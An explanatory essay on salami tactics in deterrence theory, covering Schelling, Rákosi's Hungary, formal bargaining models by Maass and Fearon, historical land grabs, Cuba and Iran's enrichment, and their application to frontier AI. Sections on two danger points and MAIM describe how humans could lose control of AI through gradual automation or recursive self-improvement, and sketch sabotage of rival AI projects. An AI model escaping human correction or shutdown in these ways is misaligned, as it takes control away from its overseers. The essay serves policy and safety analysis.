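# Salami tactics and incremental progress toward dangerous AI

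## What are salami tactics, and what would they mean for dangerous AI?

Salami tactics are small steps that add up to a large change, with no single step large enough to provoke a serious response. The name comes from eating a salami one thin slice at a time until none is left. The idea developed in party politics and the study of war. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems also improve step by step, and some people fear that these steps lead to very dangerous AI.

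The best-known illustration of salami tactics comes from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). A parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in, and the parent lets it pass because that is not quite "in the water". The child stands up, and no more of the child is wet than before. Then the child wades about without going any deeper. While the parent wonders whether wading counts, the child goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out with all the walking back and forth. Before long the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

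No move technically breaks the order, because nobody said exactly what "in" means. The parent also compares each new position with the last one, which they have already tolerated, rather than with staying dry. Standing in the shallows hardly differs from sitting with wet feet. Punishment looks out of proportion at every stage, because the child has gone only a few centimetres deeper.

Schelling thought that most commitments between states have the same weakness. Some are vague on purpose. President Eisenhower's government announced that an attack on Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island off the Chinese coast, might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa (now Taiwan). Other commitments are vague because nobody can spell them out in full. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border,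 so the commitment has some threshold below which it does not operate, and that threshold is usually unclear. An intruder can probe for it by stopping a convoy or flying over a border, and call it an accident if the other side objects. If nobody objects, the incident becomes a precedent, and the intruder does it again on a larger scale.

*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, illustrates this with a scenario set in Cold War Berlin. After some border clashes, the Soviet Union sends in a Red Army division, supposedly to keep things calm. Then the corridor to West Berlin is closed, which is justified as an exercise of sovereignty. As the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them while Soviet tanks keep everyone else out. The Soviet side can explain why each move is not an invasion, but together the moves give it control of Berlin.

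Schelling thought salami tactics could fail. The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time and misjudged how much the United States would tolerate. The Korean War may also have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. Vagueness about the threshold for a response can also deter an intruder, because even a small trespass is a gamble against a state known for sometimes reacting when it need not. Schelling suggested that an occasional booby trap might partly substitute for a reliable trip-wire.

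### From Budapest to the Cold War

The term comes from Hungary. In the election of November 1945, the Hungarian Communists, led by Mátyás Rákosi, won 17 per cent of the vote. The Smallholders' Party, which most of the peasantry supported, won 56 per cent. In his February speech *How we took over Hungary*, Rákosi (1952) explained how the Communists came to rule the country despite losing that election. They began with modest demands, so that their opponents would not join forces, and then demanded more. They first asked for state control of the banks and later for nationalisation, and they asked for the mines before the machine factories. They took over industry in four or five phases.

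The Communists dealt with the Smallholders more cleverly, by demanding that the party throw out its own "reactionaries". In March 1946, after a demonstration by more than 40,000 workers in Budapest, the party expelled 21 of its deputies. More expulsions followed, and the party began to fall apart. Rákosi said the Communists had called this work "Salami Tactics". The Smallholders did much of this work themselves, presumably because each expulsion seemed less damaging than a fight.

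People were using the image before the speech. Barry Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's quotations for the term, one of which describes people in Budapest joking in June 1947 that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. The dictionary's first quotation with the full phrase dates from 1952.

Rákosi told the story as the victor, and his account probably makes the takeover look more planned than it was. It also includes a large exception to the slice-by-slice method, which TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics* singled out in April 1952. The Communists insisted on complete control of the secret police from the first day. Soviet troops were also in the country, and Rákosi admitted that their presence ruled out an armed revolt. So the small steps worked in a place where one side already held most of the force.

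Schelling applied the term to the Cold War. He used "slices" to mean pieces of another state's commitments, whereas Rákosi had meant politicians. Schelling's sense is the one that matters for deterrence.

### A definition

For decades most writers used the phrase "salami tactics" loosely. In *Salami Tactics*, Richard Maass (2021) sought to fix its meaning by defining it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to make cumulative gains without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so that the other must either accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. Moving a patrol route, building a fort, or occupying a town can each be a fait accompli.

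Maass's definition has four parts. The two sides must be enduring rivals who each count the other's gain as their own loss, so a one-off land grab between states with no such history doesn't qualify. The moves must be faits accomplis rather than demands or threats. Each must be limited, so that the victim's loss is too small to be worth reversing. Finally, there must be a prospect of repetition, meaning that the hope of further gains is part of the aggressor's reason for making a move. The aggressor doesn't need a master plan, since an early success can open up chances that nobody foresaw, and a single attempt made with that hope still counts even if it fails and goes no further.

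The fait accompli makes salami tactics effective because it leaves the other side to take the next risk. Schelling explained this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before a collision, there is often a moment when only one driver can still stop, and the law holds that driver responsible. In strategy, when both sides dread a crash, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges matters to its own liking and leaves the other with the last chance to turn aside. For example, once someone has parked a car across a road, they need to do nothing more, and anyone who wants it gone must decide to ram it.

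Once an aggressor has seized a small island, it is the defender who has to worry about starting a war. Maass quotes two earlier scholars of crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". Even a furious defender may rationally conclude that the island is not worth a war. Maass also sets out this calculation as a formal model.

### Deterrence and red lines

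Deterrence discourages an act through fear of what will follow. Schelling contrasted it with "compellence", his word for threats meant to make somebody do something, such as withdraw. A state that wants to deter can announce a limit, lay a minefield and wait, perhaps for ever. To compel, it has to make the first move and set a deadline, or the other side can stall. It must also say what would satisfy it, because "Go back" leaves open how far, while "Stop where you are" is clear.

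A fait accompli is appealing because it turns a problem of deterrence into one of compellence overnight, without changing either side's military strength.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens consequences that outweigh the gains. To keep a child out of a river, a parent could fence off the bank (denial) or threaten no ice cream for a week (punishment). Between states, denial might mean fortifying places that a rival could seize quickly, and punishment might mean economic sanctions or, at the extreme, war. Punishment is particularly weak against thin slices because the threat has to be believable for each slice, and hardly anybody believes a threat of war over a border fence.

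A red line is a stated or understood limit that should trigger a response when crossed. It works best where there is a sharp break for it to follow, so the parent at the river would have found "keep your shoes on" an easier rule to enforce. Schelling worried about cases with no such break, where acts range continuously from a minor trespass to a major affront, because an intruder can then increase the pressure so gradually that no single move warrants the promised response.

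### Two danger points

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers also advance in steps, such as a new model, an update to an old one, a larger training run, or wider use of AI in their own research. The fear is that these steps lead to a danger point, a level of capability or autonomy at which a developer could lose control of its system or a state could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Nobody knows where that point is, whereas the parent could see where the deep water began.

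Decisive advantage and loss of control are different dangers that are often confused. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states should handle AI far beyond human ability, discusses both. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, could not resist the leader. The paper calls this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser kind of dominance that would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Its examples, which it presents as conjectures, are weapons that AI might make possible: sensors that reveal where submarines are hiding, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

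Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In one, somebody might release a capable agent without safeguards, which would take only one decision. In another, companies and armies might come to depend on automation a little at a time. AI systems write the emails, then run the projects, then manage supply chains too complex for any person, until switching them off would wreck the economy that relies on them. The paper calls this "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves some time or money. This closely resembles salami tactics, except that there is no opponent, and the people who lose control take every step themselves.

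The remaining route is fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The researchers judge that people who started such a process at full speed, with the best safeguards available at the time of writing, would probably lose control of it. No experiment backs this argument, and one would be hard to do because, as they point out, nobody can safely run repeated large-scale trials of the later stages.

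The distinction matters because a decisive advantage harms the other side, while loss of control harms everyone, including the state that took the step. A state that gains a decisive advantage wanted it, so a rival who hopes to prevent this faces the old problem of deterring an ambitious opponent, and Maass's definition fits this case well enough. A government that knew exactly where the danger of losing control lay would have a strong reason to stop short of it, even without any threat from abroad. But governments do not know, and they may decide to gamble. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

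The same project can still lead to either danger. An intelligence recursion might give its owner a decisive advantage if it stays under control, or be a catastrophe for everyone if it escapes control, so a rival has reason to fear it either way.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their main proposal on that double fear. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or degrading a training run. If that failed, they could mount open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying the data centres would not help much, because construction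 would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in. They therefore present MAIM as a description of where the great powers already stand. Maintaining it would require clear understandings about which attack would follow which provocation, data centres far from cities, and inspections that let states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. In deterrence theory, this is mostly deterrence by denial, since the sabotage makes the project fail, with some punishment held in reserve.

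The scheme depends on somebody deciding that a project has gone too far. According to the paper, a state can expect sabotage once any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The paper lists defining escalation thresholds among its "wicked problems", open-ended ones that no technical fix will settle. Critics dispute whether the threat of sabotage could work against a rival that advances only in small steps. Each new model is a little better than the one before, and each new task that a laboratory hands over to its AI systems resembles the last. Could a state or a company reach a danger point through steps that nobody finds worth stopping?

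## Why might a rational rival let every small step pass?

Tolerating a small step can be the sensible choice every time, so a rival that does so isn't necessarily weak or inattentive. Maass shows this for a rival that doesn't know how many more steps are coming. In an older model, the rival knows exactly what is coming and still gives way.

### When retaliation isn't worth it

In the *Salami Tactics* model, one state decides whether to make a fait accompli, and its rival then decides whether to accept it or retaliate. Retaliation can be war or a lesser punishment, such as sanctions.

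Suppose that a step costs the rival an amount of influence, i. The rival also expects the step to lead to further losses, x. If it accepts the step, it loses i + x. If it retaliates, it pays a cost r and has a probability v of reversing the step. The attempt fails with probability 1 − v, and then the rival loses i + x on top of what it spent. So it does better to accept when

i + x < r + (1 − v)(i + x),

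which simplifies to

r > v(i + x).

A rational rival lets a step pass when it would lose more by retaliating than retaliation would save it on average.

The aggressor makes a similar calculation. If it expects the rival to accept, a step is worth taking whenever the influence it brings, plus any later gains it makes possible, exceeds what the aggressor loses by taking it. Maass separates the aggressor's expected future gains from the rival's expected future losses because the rival can only guess at the aggressor's plans. The aggressor is in the strongest position when it intends to continue but the rival thinks it will stop.

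Putting the two decisions together, Maass finds five circumstances that favour salami tactics:

1. Retaliation would cost the rival a lot.
2. The rival would probably fail to reverse the step.
3. The step is cheap to carry out.
4. The rival has little fear of further steps.
5. The aggressor expects further gains.

An aggressor can shift most of these odds in its favor. It can threaten to hit back, or fortify whatever it has taken. It can pick a target at the edge of the rival's interests and rely on sympathetic locals for much of the effort. To calm fears about the future, it can say it wants nothing more, or blame the move on private citizens or a lost patrol. But each new step makes these reassurances harder to believe.

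A state may also go ahead when it fully expects retaliation. Suppose both sides value a step at 30, counting what may follow, and that sanctions would hurt the rival by only 2 and have a one in ten chance of reversing the step. The rival imposes them because they save it 3 on average. But the aggressor has a nine in ten chance of keeping its gain, which is worth 27 on average. If the sanctions hurt it by 15, it still comes out 12 ahead, so it will go ahead unless the step has other drawbacks that outweigh this. Retaliation can therefore follow every step without ending the series.

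### An example with ten steps

Suppose retaliation harms the rival by the equivalent of 10 units of influence and works half the time, so r = 10 and v = 0.5. If the aggressor takes 30 units at once, the rival retaliates, because this saves it 15 units on average, which is more than the harm of 10. But suppose the aggressor takes the 30 units in ten steps of 3, and the rival judges each step by itself. Retaliating against a step would save only 1.5 units on average and still do 10 units of harm, so the rival accepts every step and loses all 30 units.

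But if the rival recognises the first step as the start of all ten, i is 3 and x is 27. Retaliation again saves 15, so the rival resists at once, even though the first step is worth only 3. The tactic works only if the rival fails to connect the steps or doubts that more will follow.

A rival may rationally let the first step pass if it has moderate doubt that the rest will follow. Suppose it thinks that either all nine remaining steps will follow or none will. With these numbers, resisting is the better choice only if it puts the chance of the full series above about 63 per cent, so it could reasonably not resist the first step even if it thought the full series more likely than not.

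A rival can also recognize the plan too late. Suppose the aggressor entrenches each gain, so that retaliation can undo only the latest step and prevent later ones. After three steps, 21 units are still at stake, and resisting the fourth is barely worthwhile because the rival would save 10.5 units and lose 10. After four steps, only 18 units are left, and from then on even a rival that fully understands the plan has no reason to fight.

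All this assumes that one successful act of retaliation ends the series. If the aggressor would try again, the rival has to give up 10 each time to avoid losing 1.5, and seeing the whole pattern doesn't help it.

### How much should a first step alarm a rival?

The rival's decision depends heavily on its estimate of x, and the first step is itself evidence about x. *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (Gurantz and Hirsch, 2017) models a defender who fears what a challenger will do later. It finds that, under some conditions, even a very minor trespass works as a test of the challenger's future belligerence, presumably because a state that risks war for something trivial wants more than that. In Maass's terms, taking the step raises x, which makes a threat to fight over the step believable. This can hold even if the defender initially thought the challenger was probably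 not belligerent. Fear helps the defender in this model, because a defender who worried less would have a less credible threat.

A rival may also have reason to wait. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a challenger that can make a small first attack and then a larger one. Some challengers will make the first attack whatever happens, and some of those will then stop. The paper's example is Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974 and did not try to take the Greek part of the island in the following 49 years. Other challengers are opportunists who attack only if they expect to gain from it.

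A defender who punishes the first attack uses resources on challengers who were about to stop anyway. A firm commitment to punish the second attack deters opportunists just as well, and it requires no resources if the challenger stops after the first. So a strong defender may sensibly tolerate the first attack. The main exception is when challengers doubt the defender's strength. A strong defender may then punish early to prove its strength, while a weak one backs down and suffers the second attack.

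It makes sense for a defender to wait if the challenger's second step will be bigger than its first. A challenger using salami tactics exploits this patience by keeping the second step as small as the first, so the defender keeps waiting for a large attack that never comes.

Treisman (2004) argues that a state may also let a step pass because fighting uses up resources it needs to fight or deter its next challenger. Even a highly resolved state may therefore choose what Treisman calls "rational appeasement". For a state with several rivals, r is larger than the losses from the immediate quarrel.

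### A rival that foresees everything

Fearon (1996) showed in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that even a rival who foresees all ten steps often won't resist the first.

Two states divide a territory. The aggressor's share is x, which now stands for land rather than the rival's expected losses. In each period the aggressor announces a new division, and the rival either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war gets the whole territory forever. The aggressor's chance of winning, p(x), depends on how much land it held before its latest grab, because it hasn't had time to turn the new land into military strength. If the rival accepts, the aggressor enters the next period stronger. Both states know all of this from the start.

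The rival's cost of fighting a war, c, also matters, as does δ, the weight the states put on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, they value something next year at nine-tenths of its value today, so holding the whole territory forever is worth ten times as much as holding it for one year.

In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a state with 60 per cent of the land has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Suppose the aggressor demands an extra piece of size s. Conceding it costs the rival s this year. Because the land also carries power, the rival's prospects shrink by the same amount in every later year, and the total cost is s/(1 − δ). In exchange, the rival puts off a war by a year. Since a cost paid next year counts for only δ times as much, the delay is worth c(1 − δ). The aggressor asks for as much as the rival will concede without fighting, which is the point where the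 two amounts are equal:

s/(1 − δ) = c(1 − δ), so s = c(1 − δ)².

With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, each step is 0.01 of the whole territory. If the two states start with half each, the aggressor needs about 50 steps to take the rest, and the rival never fights even though it foresees every step.

A rational state might agree to disappear step by step because most of the loss lies far in the future. On this scale, holding half the territory forever is worth 5 to the rival. If it fights at the start, it can expect 4, which is 5 minus war losses of 1. If it concedes all 50 steps, the land it holds along the way is also worth about 4, because it keeps most of its land for the years it cares about most. The aggressor sizes each step so that fighting is never quite better than conceding.

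Foresight does slow the rival's losses. If the land gave no military advantage, the aggressor would make a single demand of c(1 − δ), or 0.1 of the territory, and then stop. When land brings power, the rival resists harder and the aggressor needs ten steps to take the same tenth, but it then keeps going. The steps shrink quickly as the states care more about the future. With δ = 0.99, each step would be 0.0001 of the territory, and taking the second half would need about 5,000 steps. Doubling c, the cost of war, doubles the size of every step.

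Fearon concluded that salami tactics generally work, since a threat to fight over a thin enough slice isn't credible. But in the simplest case, p(x) = x, this result depends on the aggressor making take-it-or-leave-it demands, which give it all the bargaining power. Under other bargaining rules, the outcome in this case could be very different.

### When the concessions stop

Whether the rival disappears depends mainly on how sharply military power responds to gains in territory. Fearon measures this by b, the slope of p(x) around an even split. If b is 0.5, an extra percentage point of land raises a state's chance of victory by half a point, so even a fairly small state can defend itself. Fearon calls this defence dominance. Under offence dominance, with b at 1.5 for example, an extra point of land raises that chance by one and a half points, and small gains make conquest much easier.

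Keeping c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and starting from an even split, the model gives these results:

| Slope b | First step | Later steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (defence dominance) | 0.018 | Each about 9 per cent smaller than the last | The aggressor's share settles at 0.7 |
| 1 (p(x) = x) | 0.010 | All the same size | The rival disappears after about 50 steps |
| 1.5 (offence dominance) | 0.007 | Most about 3 per cent larger than the last | The rival disappears after about 30 steps |

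The aggressor's first step is largest under defence dominance, the case that ends safely, so a small opening demand isn't a good sign. In that case, each concession shrinks the rival's territory faster than its military strength. Fighting becomes more attractive compared with keeping what is left, and eventually the aggressor has to stop. Fearon's formula for the stopping point is 1/2 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b), which is close to an even split if war does little damage (small c) or the states are patient (δ near 1).

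Under offence dominance, each concession weakens the rival disproportionately, so the next demand can be larger. The formula then gives a tipping point, 0.3 with these numbers. If the state making the demands holds more than that, it eventually takes everything, but if it holds less, it has to make concessions itself, step by step, until it has almost nothing left.

Fearon shows that these patterns hold under many sets of bargaining rules, as long as either side can choose war in every period. The result covers cases where each state would rather fight than live forever with certain divisions, and where land keeps moving in one direction. Under defence dominance, the concessions lead towards a rough balance unless one state starts with very little. Under offence dominance, they eliminate or nearly eliminate the weaker state once the split is uneven enough. A roughly even split may also last,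 depending on the rules.

### Why a jump in power can cause war

No war happens in the basic model because the odds of victory, p(x), change continuously with territory. A small enough piece of land makes only a small difference to those odds, so the aggressor can always find a demand that the rival is just willing to accept. This works only if the territory is finely divisible and neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake.

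Fearon then imagines a river halfway between two capitals. Each state can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but if it loses that bank, the other can conquer it quickly. Suppose the aggressor is strong enough to prefer war to accepting the river as a border for ever, but would be satisfied for now with a small strip on the far side. The rival refuses, because giving up the strip would leave it unable to refuse any later demand. Both states would be better off if the aggressor could make a binding promise to stop at the strip, but nobody can enforce such a promise, so they fight over land that is worth very little in itself. Fearon suggests that strategic ground such as the Golan Heights may be like this strip.

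Indivisible stakes have a similar effect. If territory changes hands only in fixed blocks, even a small block makes a sudden difference to future power. When the states care enough about the future, there are no gradual concessions. They fight if either prefers war to the present division, and otherwise the border stays where it is. If they are equally good at turning land into strength, war is a danger when the imbalance is moderate, because an even split satisfies both sides and a very lopsided one leaves the weaker side too weak to fight.

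Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to the same mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. The side about to grow stronger cannot promise the other enough of its future gains to make waiting worthwhile.

Powell also qualified the result about jumps. In Fearon's version, war causes a one-time loss, which is small relative to an endless future if the states are patient enough, so even a tiny jump can lead to war. Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits. If the state giving ground also sets the terms, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) in the probability of victory is sure to cause war. If war destroys a fifth of those benefits, that is a jump of 25 percentage points. But when the advancing state sets the terms, as it usually does in salami tactics,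 a jump of any size can still lead to war if the states are patient enough.

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, modeled shifts in power over any number of periods and found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. This is consistent with Fearon's model, where power shifts only when one state concedes something, so the aggressor can keep the peace by demanding less. In the usual models of preventive war, one side grows stronger whatever the two sides agree, for instance because its economy is growing faster.

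### Why small concessions work better than one large one

In the cases so far, the aggressor takes something and the rival tolerates it. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) instead examines a weaker state that makes concessions to be left alone.

Small, regular payments buy peace more reliably than one large payment. After a single large payment, nothing holds the aggressor to its promise, and it may be stronger than before. Regular payments give it something to lose, since a war would end them. The aggressor holds back as long as future payments are worth more to it than a war. The victim keeps paying as long as the payments cost less than a war would and it believes that paying less would start one. Some medieval cities kept the peace with stronger neighbours by paying them annual contributions.

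This can work even if the payments strengthen the aggressor, but they then have to grow. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, a war would at first bring the aggressor an income of 1. Tribute makes the aggressor stronger and war more profitable, so the payments rise. They approach a limit of about 1.6 because each extra unit of tribute adds less to the gains from war than the last.

The aggressor prefers small concessions because each is too small to fight over. The victim also prefers them, because it gets a little more restraint in return for each one and can stop conceding if the aggressor attacks. A series of small steps may therefore suit both sides at every stage, even when it ends badly for one of them.

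Schwarz and Sonin's arrangement can collapse when losses hurt more the poorer the victim gets. They construct a case in which payments strengthen the aggressor and the tribute needed to keep the peace rises without limit. The victim prefers an immediate war to those later payments, so it fights. Such risk aversion doesn't cause war in Fearon's model. The difference seems to arise because Fearon's rival can lose only its territory, while this victim faces ever-growing payments.

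Threats also work better when they can be carried out in small pieces. Schwarz and Sonin describe Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing all the letters would have embarrassed the king but also ruined d'Eon, so France didn't take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet containing a few scraps of the correspondence and some vague hints, and France agreed to pay.

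In their model, a blackmailer whose only threat is a war that would hurt both sides gets nothing. A blackmailer who can instead take visible actions that each carry some risk of war may be able to extract almost everything the victim has to give. A defender with only one drastic response is in a similar position to the first blackmailer, which is part of why r is so high when the only alternative to acceptance is war.

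### How far the models apply to AI

Nobody built these models with AI in mind, and several of their assumptions fit it badly. The states in Fearon's model know the odds of victory for every division of territory and the exact cost of a war. With frontier AI, nobody can say how much military power a more capable system would add, and a rival may not learn of a large training run until it is over. Maass's model fits these conditions better, because its rival has to guess about the future. A rival without this information could overlook a step that mattered or attack a project that was no threat.

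The models of gradual concession also apply only if the stakes can be divided finely. AI capability may improve gradually while the power it brings changes suddenly. Suppose a decisive advantage depended on one ability, such as locating every enemy submarine. The odds of victory might barely change over many generations of AI models and then rise sharply. A rival that saw the rise coming would be in the position of the state asked to give up its river bank. Fearon's continuity result requires gradual changes in power, which gradual changes in capability don't guarantee. The result is therefore not enough to show that gradual AI progress would be peaceful, although some people use it to argue this.

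A developer that trains a better model takes nothing directly from its rival. Its strength grows from within, as in models of preventive war, so Krainin's finding about slow and persistent shifts in power may be more relevant than Fearon's peaceful sequence of concessions. The developer could slow down to keep its rival from attacking, much as Fearon's aggressor limits its demands, but it would have to know how much progress the rival would tolerate.

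The biggest gap in these models is that none includes a shared catastrophe. Maass treats influence as zero-sum, and in Fearon's model only war destroys anything, so the state that takes the fiftieth step ends up with the whole territory. Losing control of an AI system would harm both sides, so the rival has a stronger reason to resist, and the advancing state has a reason to stop that Fearon's aggressor never has.

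## When have step-by-step advances succeeded, and when have they provoked a response?

If the models are right, small steps should often succeed. States have taken a good deal of land in small pieces without starting a war, but their victims have fought back more often than one might expect from the models. A weapons programme built in stages resembles AI more closely than a land grab does. Iran's rivals put up with its programme for years before attacking it.

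### Land grabs since 1918

*By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), by the political scientist Dan Altman, compares how often states seized territory by fait accompli with how often they gained it by publicly threatening another state. From 1918 to 2016, states seized territory 112 times and gained it by public threat only 13 times. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, for example, it occupied the peninsula and gambled that no war would follow, rather than threatening to attack Ukraine unless it gave the territory up.

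The comparison leaves out private threats, and a frightened state may hand over land before anyone threatens it in public. A state that seizes territory may also fail to keep it. Still, it would take a great many omitted threats to close a gap of almost nine to one.

In his earlier thesis, *Red Lines and Faits Accomplis in Interstate Coercion and Crisis* (2015), Altman found that about two-thirds of the grabs targeted a "gray area", such as an island between two countries or a stretch of border whose exact course was unclear. A state can take such a place with less risk of war, presumably because the victim can't point to a line that everybody agrees the intruder has crossed. Schelling's child at the water's edge exploited the same kind of ambiguity.

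Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman found that states now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war. They increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Attempts to conquer whole countries have become rarer, while seizures of small, poorly defended places have not.

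Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, extends the record to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports the book's finding that many wars since 1945 began with a fait accompli that somebody had misjudged. It also reports that the motives were often image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. Some of these states were therefore probably not following a long-term plan to expand.

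### How the victims responded

A separate dataset of territorial faits accomplis covers how the victims responded. In about a third of cases they made no immediate attempt to recover the land. In the other two-thirds they tried to recover it, and most of those attempts succeeded. Victims therefore reversed at least a third of the seizures, which is a poor record for a tactic meant to leave the other side with no good options.

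Victims tended to hold back only when the lost land wasn't vital and they had something to gain from restraint, such as a wider settlement or the freedom to deal with a more urgent threat. Those that tried to get the land back tended to succeed when the aggressor had miscalculated. It had expected an easy gain, and it gave up when the victim proved more determined, or foreign governments less sympathetic, than it had assumed.

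Threats alone seem to do much worse. A search of existing datasets found ten cases in which a state threatened force to reverse a fait accompli, and only one threat worked. A state that carries out a fait accompli has usually persuaded itself that its rival won't fight, and a threat rarely changes its mind. One would expect this result from Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence.

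### The attempts that never happened

These figures cover only the attempts that states went through with, not those they considered and dropped, so they don't give the odds that a small step will succeed. Suppose that governments consider 100 land grabs and deterrence prevents 90 of them. The governments go ahead with the ten where the victim looks least likely to fight, and eight succeed. A dataset would show a success rate of 80 per cent, even though deterrence had prevented nine out of ten of the land grabs considered.

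Victims, too, choose when to act, and they try to recover land when they think they can. Their high success rate is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if they had tried in the cases they let pass. The data may also miss the smallest advances, such as a patrol that goes a little further each month.

Another gap matters more for salami tactics. Altman counts single land grabs, whereas Maass's definition requires the prospect of a series. We can't learn from a count of single grabs how often a state that got away with one went on to take more. Individual cases are more useful for that.

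### Florida and Cuba

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass describes at length how the United States took Florida from Spain in steps. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in Spanish West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. In 1812 another of his agents gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who seized a border town and Amelia Island. Madison disavowed them when Britain protested, but he also told the governor of Georgia not to force them to give the land back. Mobile surrendered to the Americans in 1813 without a fight. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida to fight the Seminoles and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. The following year, Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida.

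Spain's leaders understood what was going on and called it "Machiavellian", but they gave in because Spain was too weak to fight. Civil war had weakened the country, rebels were breaking up its empire in Latin America, and in October 1818 Britain persuaded the other European powers to refuse it military help. John Quincy Adams, the American Secretary of State, added to the pressure by threatening to recognise the rebel republics. The American steps also grew larger as Spain got weaker, from the one agent Madison began with to the more than 1,000 men Jackson marched in with.

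The Soviet Union's attempt to put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962 provoked an American response. Over the summer, the Soviet Union shipped conventional weapons and anti-aircraft missiles to the island, and the United States tolerated them. In September, President Kennedy publicly said the United States would not accept offensive missiles there. Moscow was already sending them in secret and hoped to reveal them once they were in place. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, before they were finished.

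Kennedy then found a response between acceptance and war. A naval blockade stopped further deliveries without attacking anyone. Moscow now had to decide whether its ships would force their way through, so it again had the last clear chance to avoid a collision. Altman treats the crisis as a contest in which each side tries to gain ground without firing on the other. The United States also had far stronger forces nearby and was preparing to use them. The Soviet Union gave up the position it had tried to take, withdrawing the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

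Sending the missiles was a much larger step than any of Moscow's earlier shipments, and the Americans found them while they could still do something about it. Spain also saw each loss as it happened, but it had no workable response.

### Iran and the 20 per cent line

A state that builds a forbidden weapon in stages seizes no territory, so its rivals have to decide how close to a finished weapon they will let it get.

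Iran's rivals have mostly watched its uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations generally use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bombs need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country can move towards a bomb while saying it is making reactor fuel. The percentages also understate progress, because roughly nine-tenths of the work of getting to 90 per cent is done by the time uranium reaches 20 per cent.

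In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to move quickly to a bomb. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following summer at the latest. Analysts put the amount at about 240 kilograms, in the gas form that centrifuges use.

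Iran kept producing 20 per cent uranium but stayed below the line. International inspectors counted about 91 kilograms of it in gas form in August 2012 and about 196 kilograms in November 2013. By then Iran had made more than 400 kilograms, but it had turned much of this into an oxide for research-reactor fuel, and it would have had to convert the oxide back to gas before enriching it further. Later that month Iran agreed to stop enriching to 20 per cent and to dilute or convert its remaining 20 per cent gas.

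The red line may have worked, but Iran had started converting the gas before Netanyahu's speech, so the speech can't be the whole explanation. Iran also kept advancing in ways that the line didn't cover. By mid-2013 it had installed about 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type at its Natanz plant, which would have shortened any later attempt to build a bomb.

### From 20 per cent to 60

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments "on a step-by-step basis", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By February 2021 Iran had stopped carrying them out altogether.

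Iran announced many of these steps in advance and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief, so they were partly a form of bargaining and not quite salami tactics in Maass's sense. But each one was still a fait accompli.

| Date | Change in Iran's programme | Did a state openly attack its nuclear sites? |
|---|---|---|
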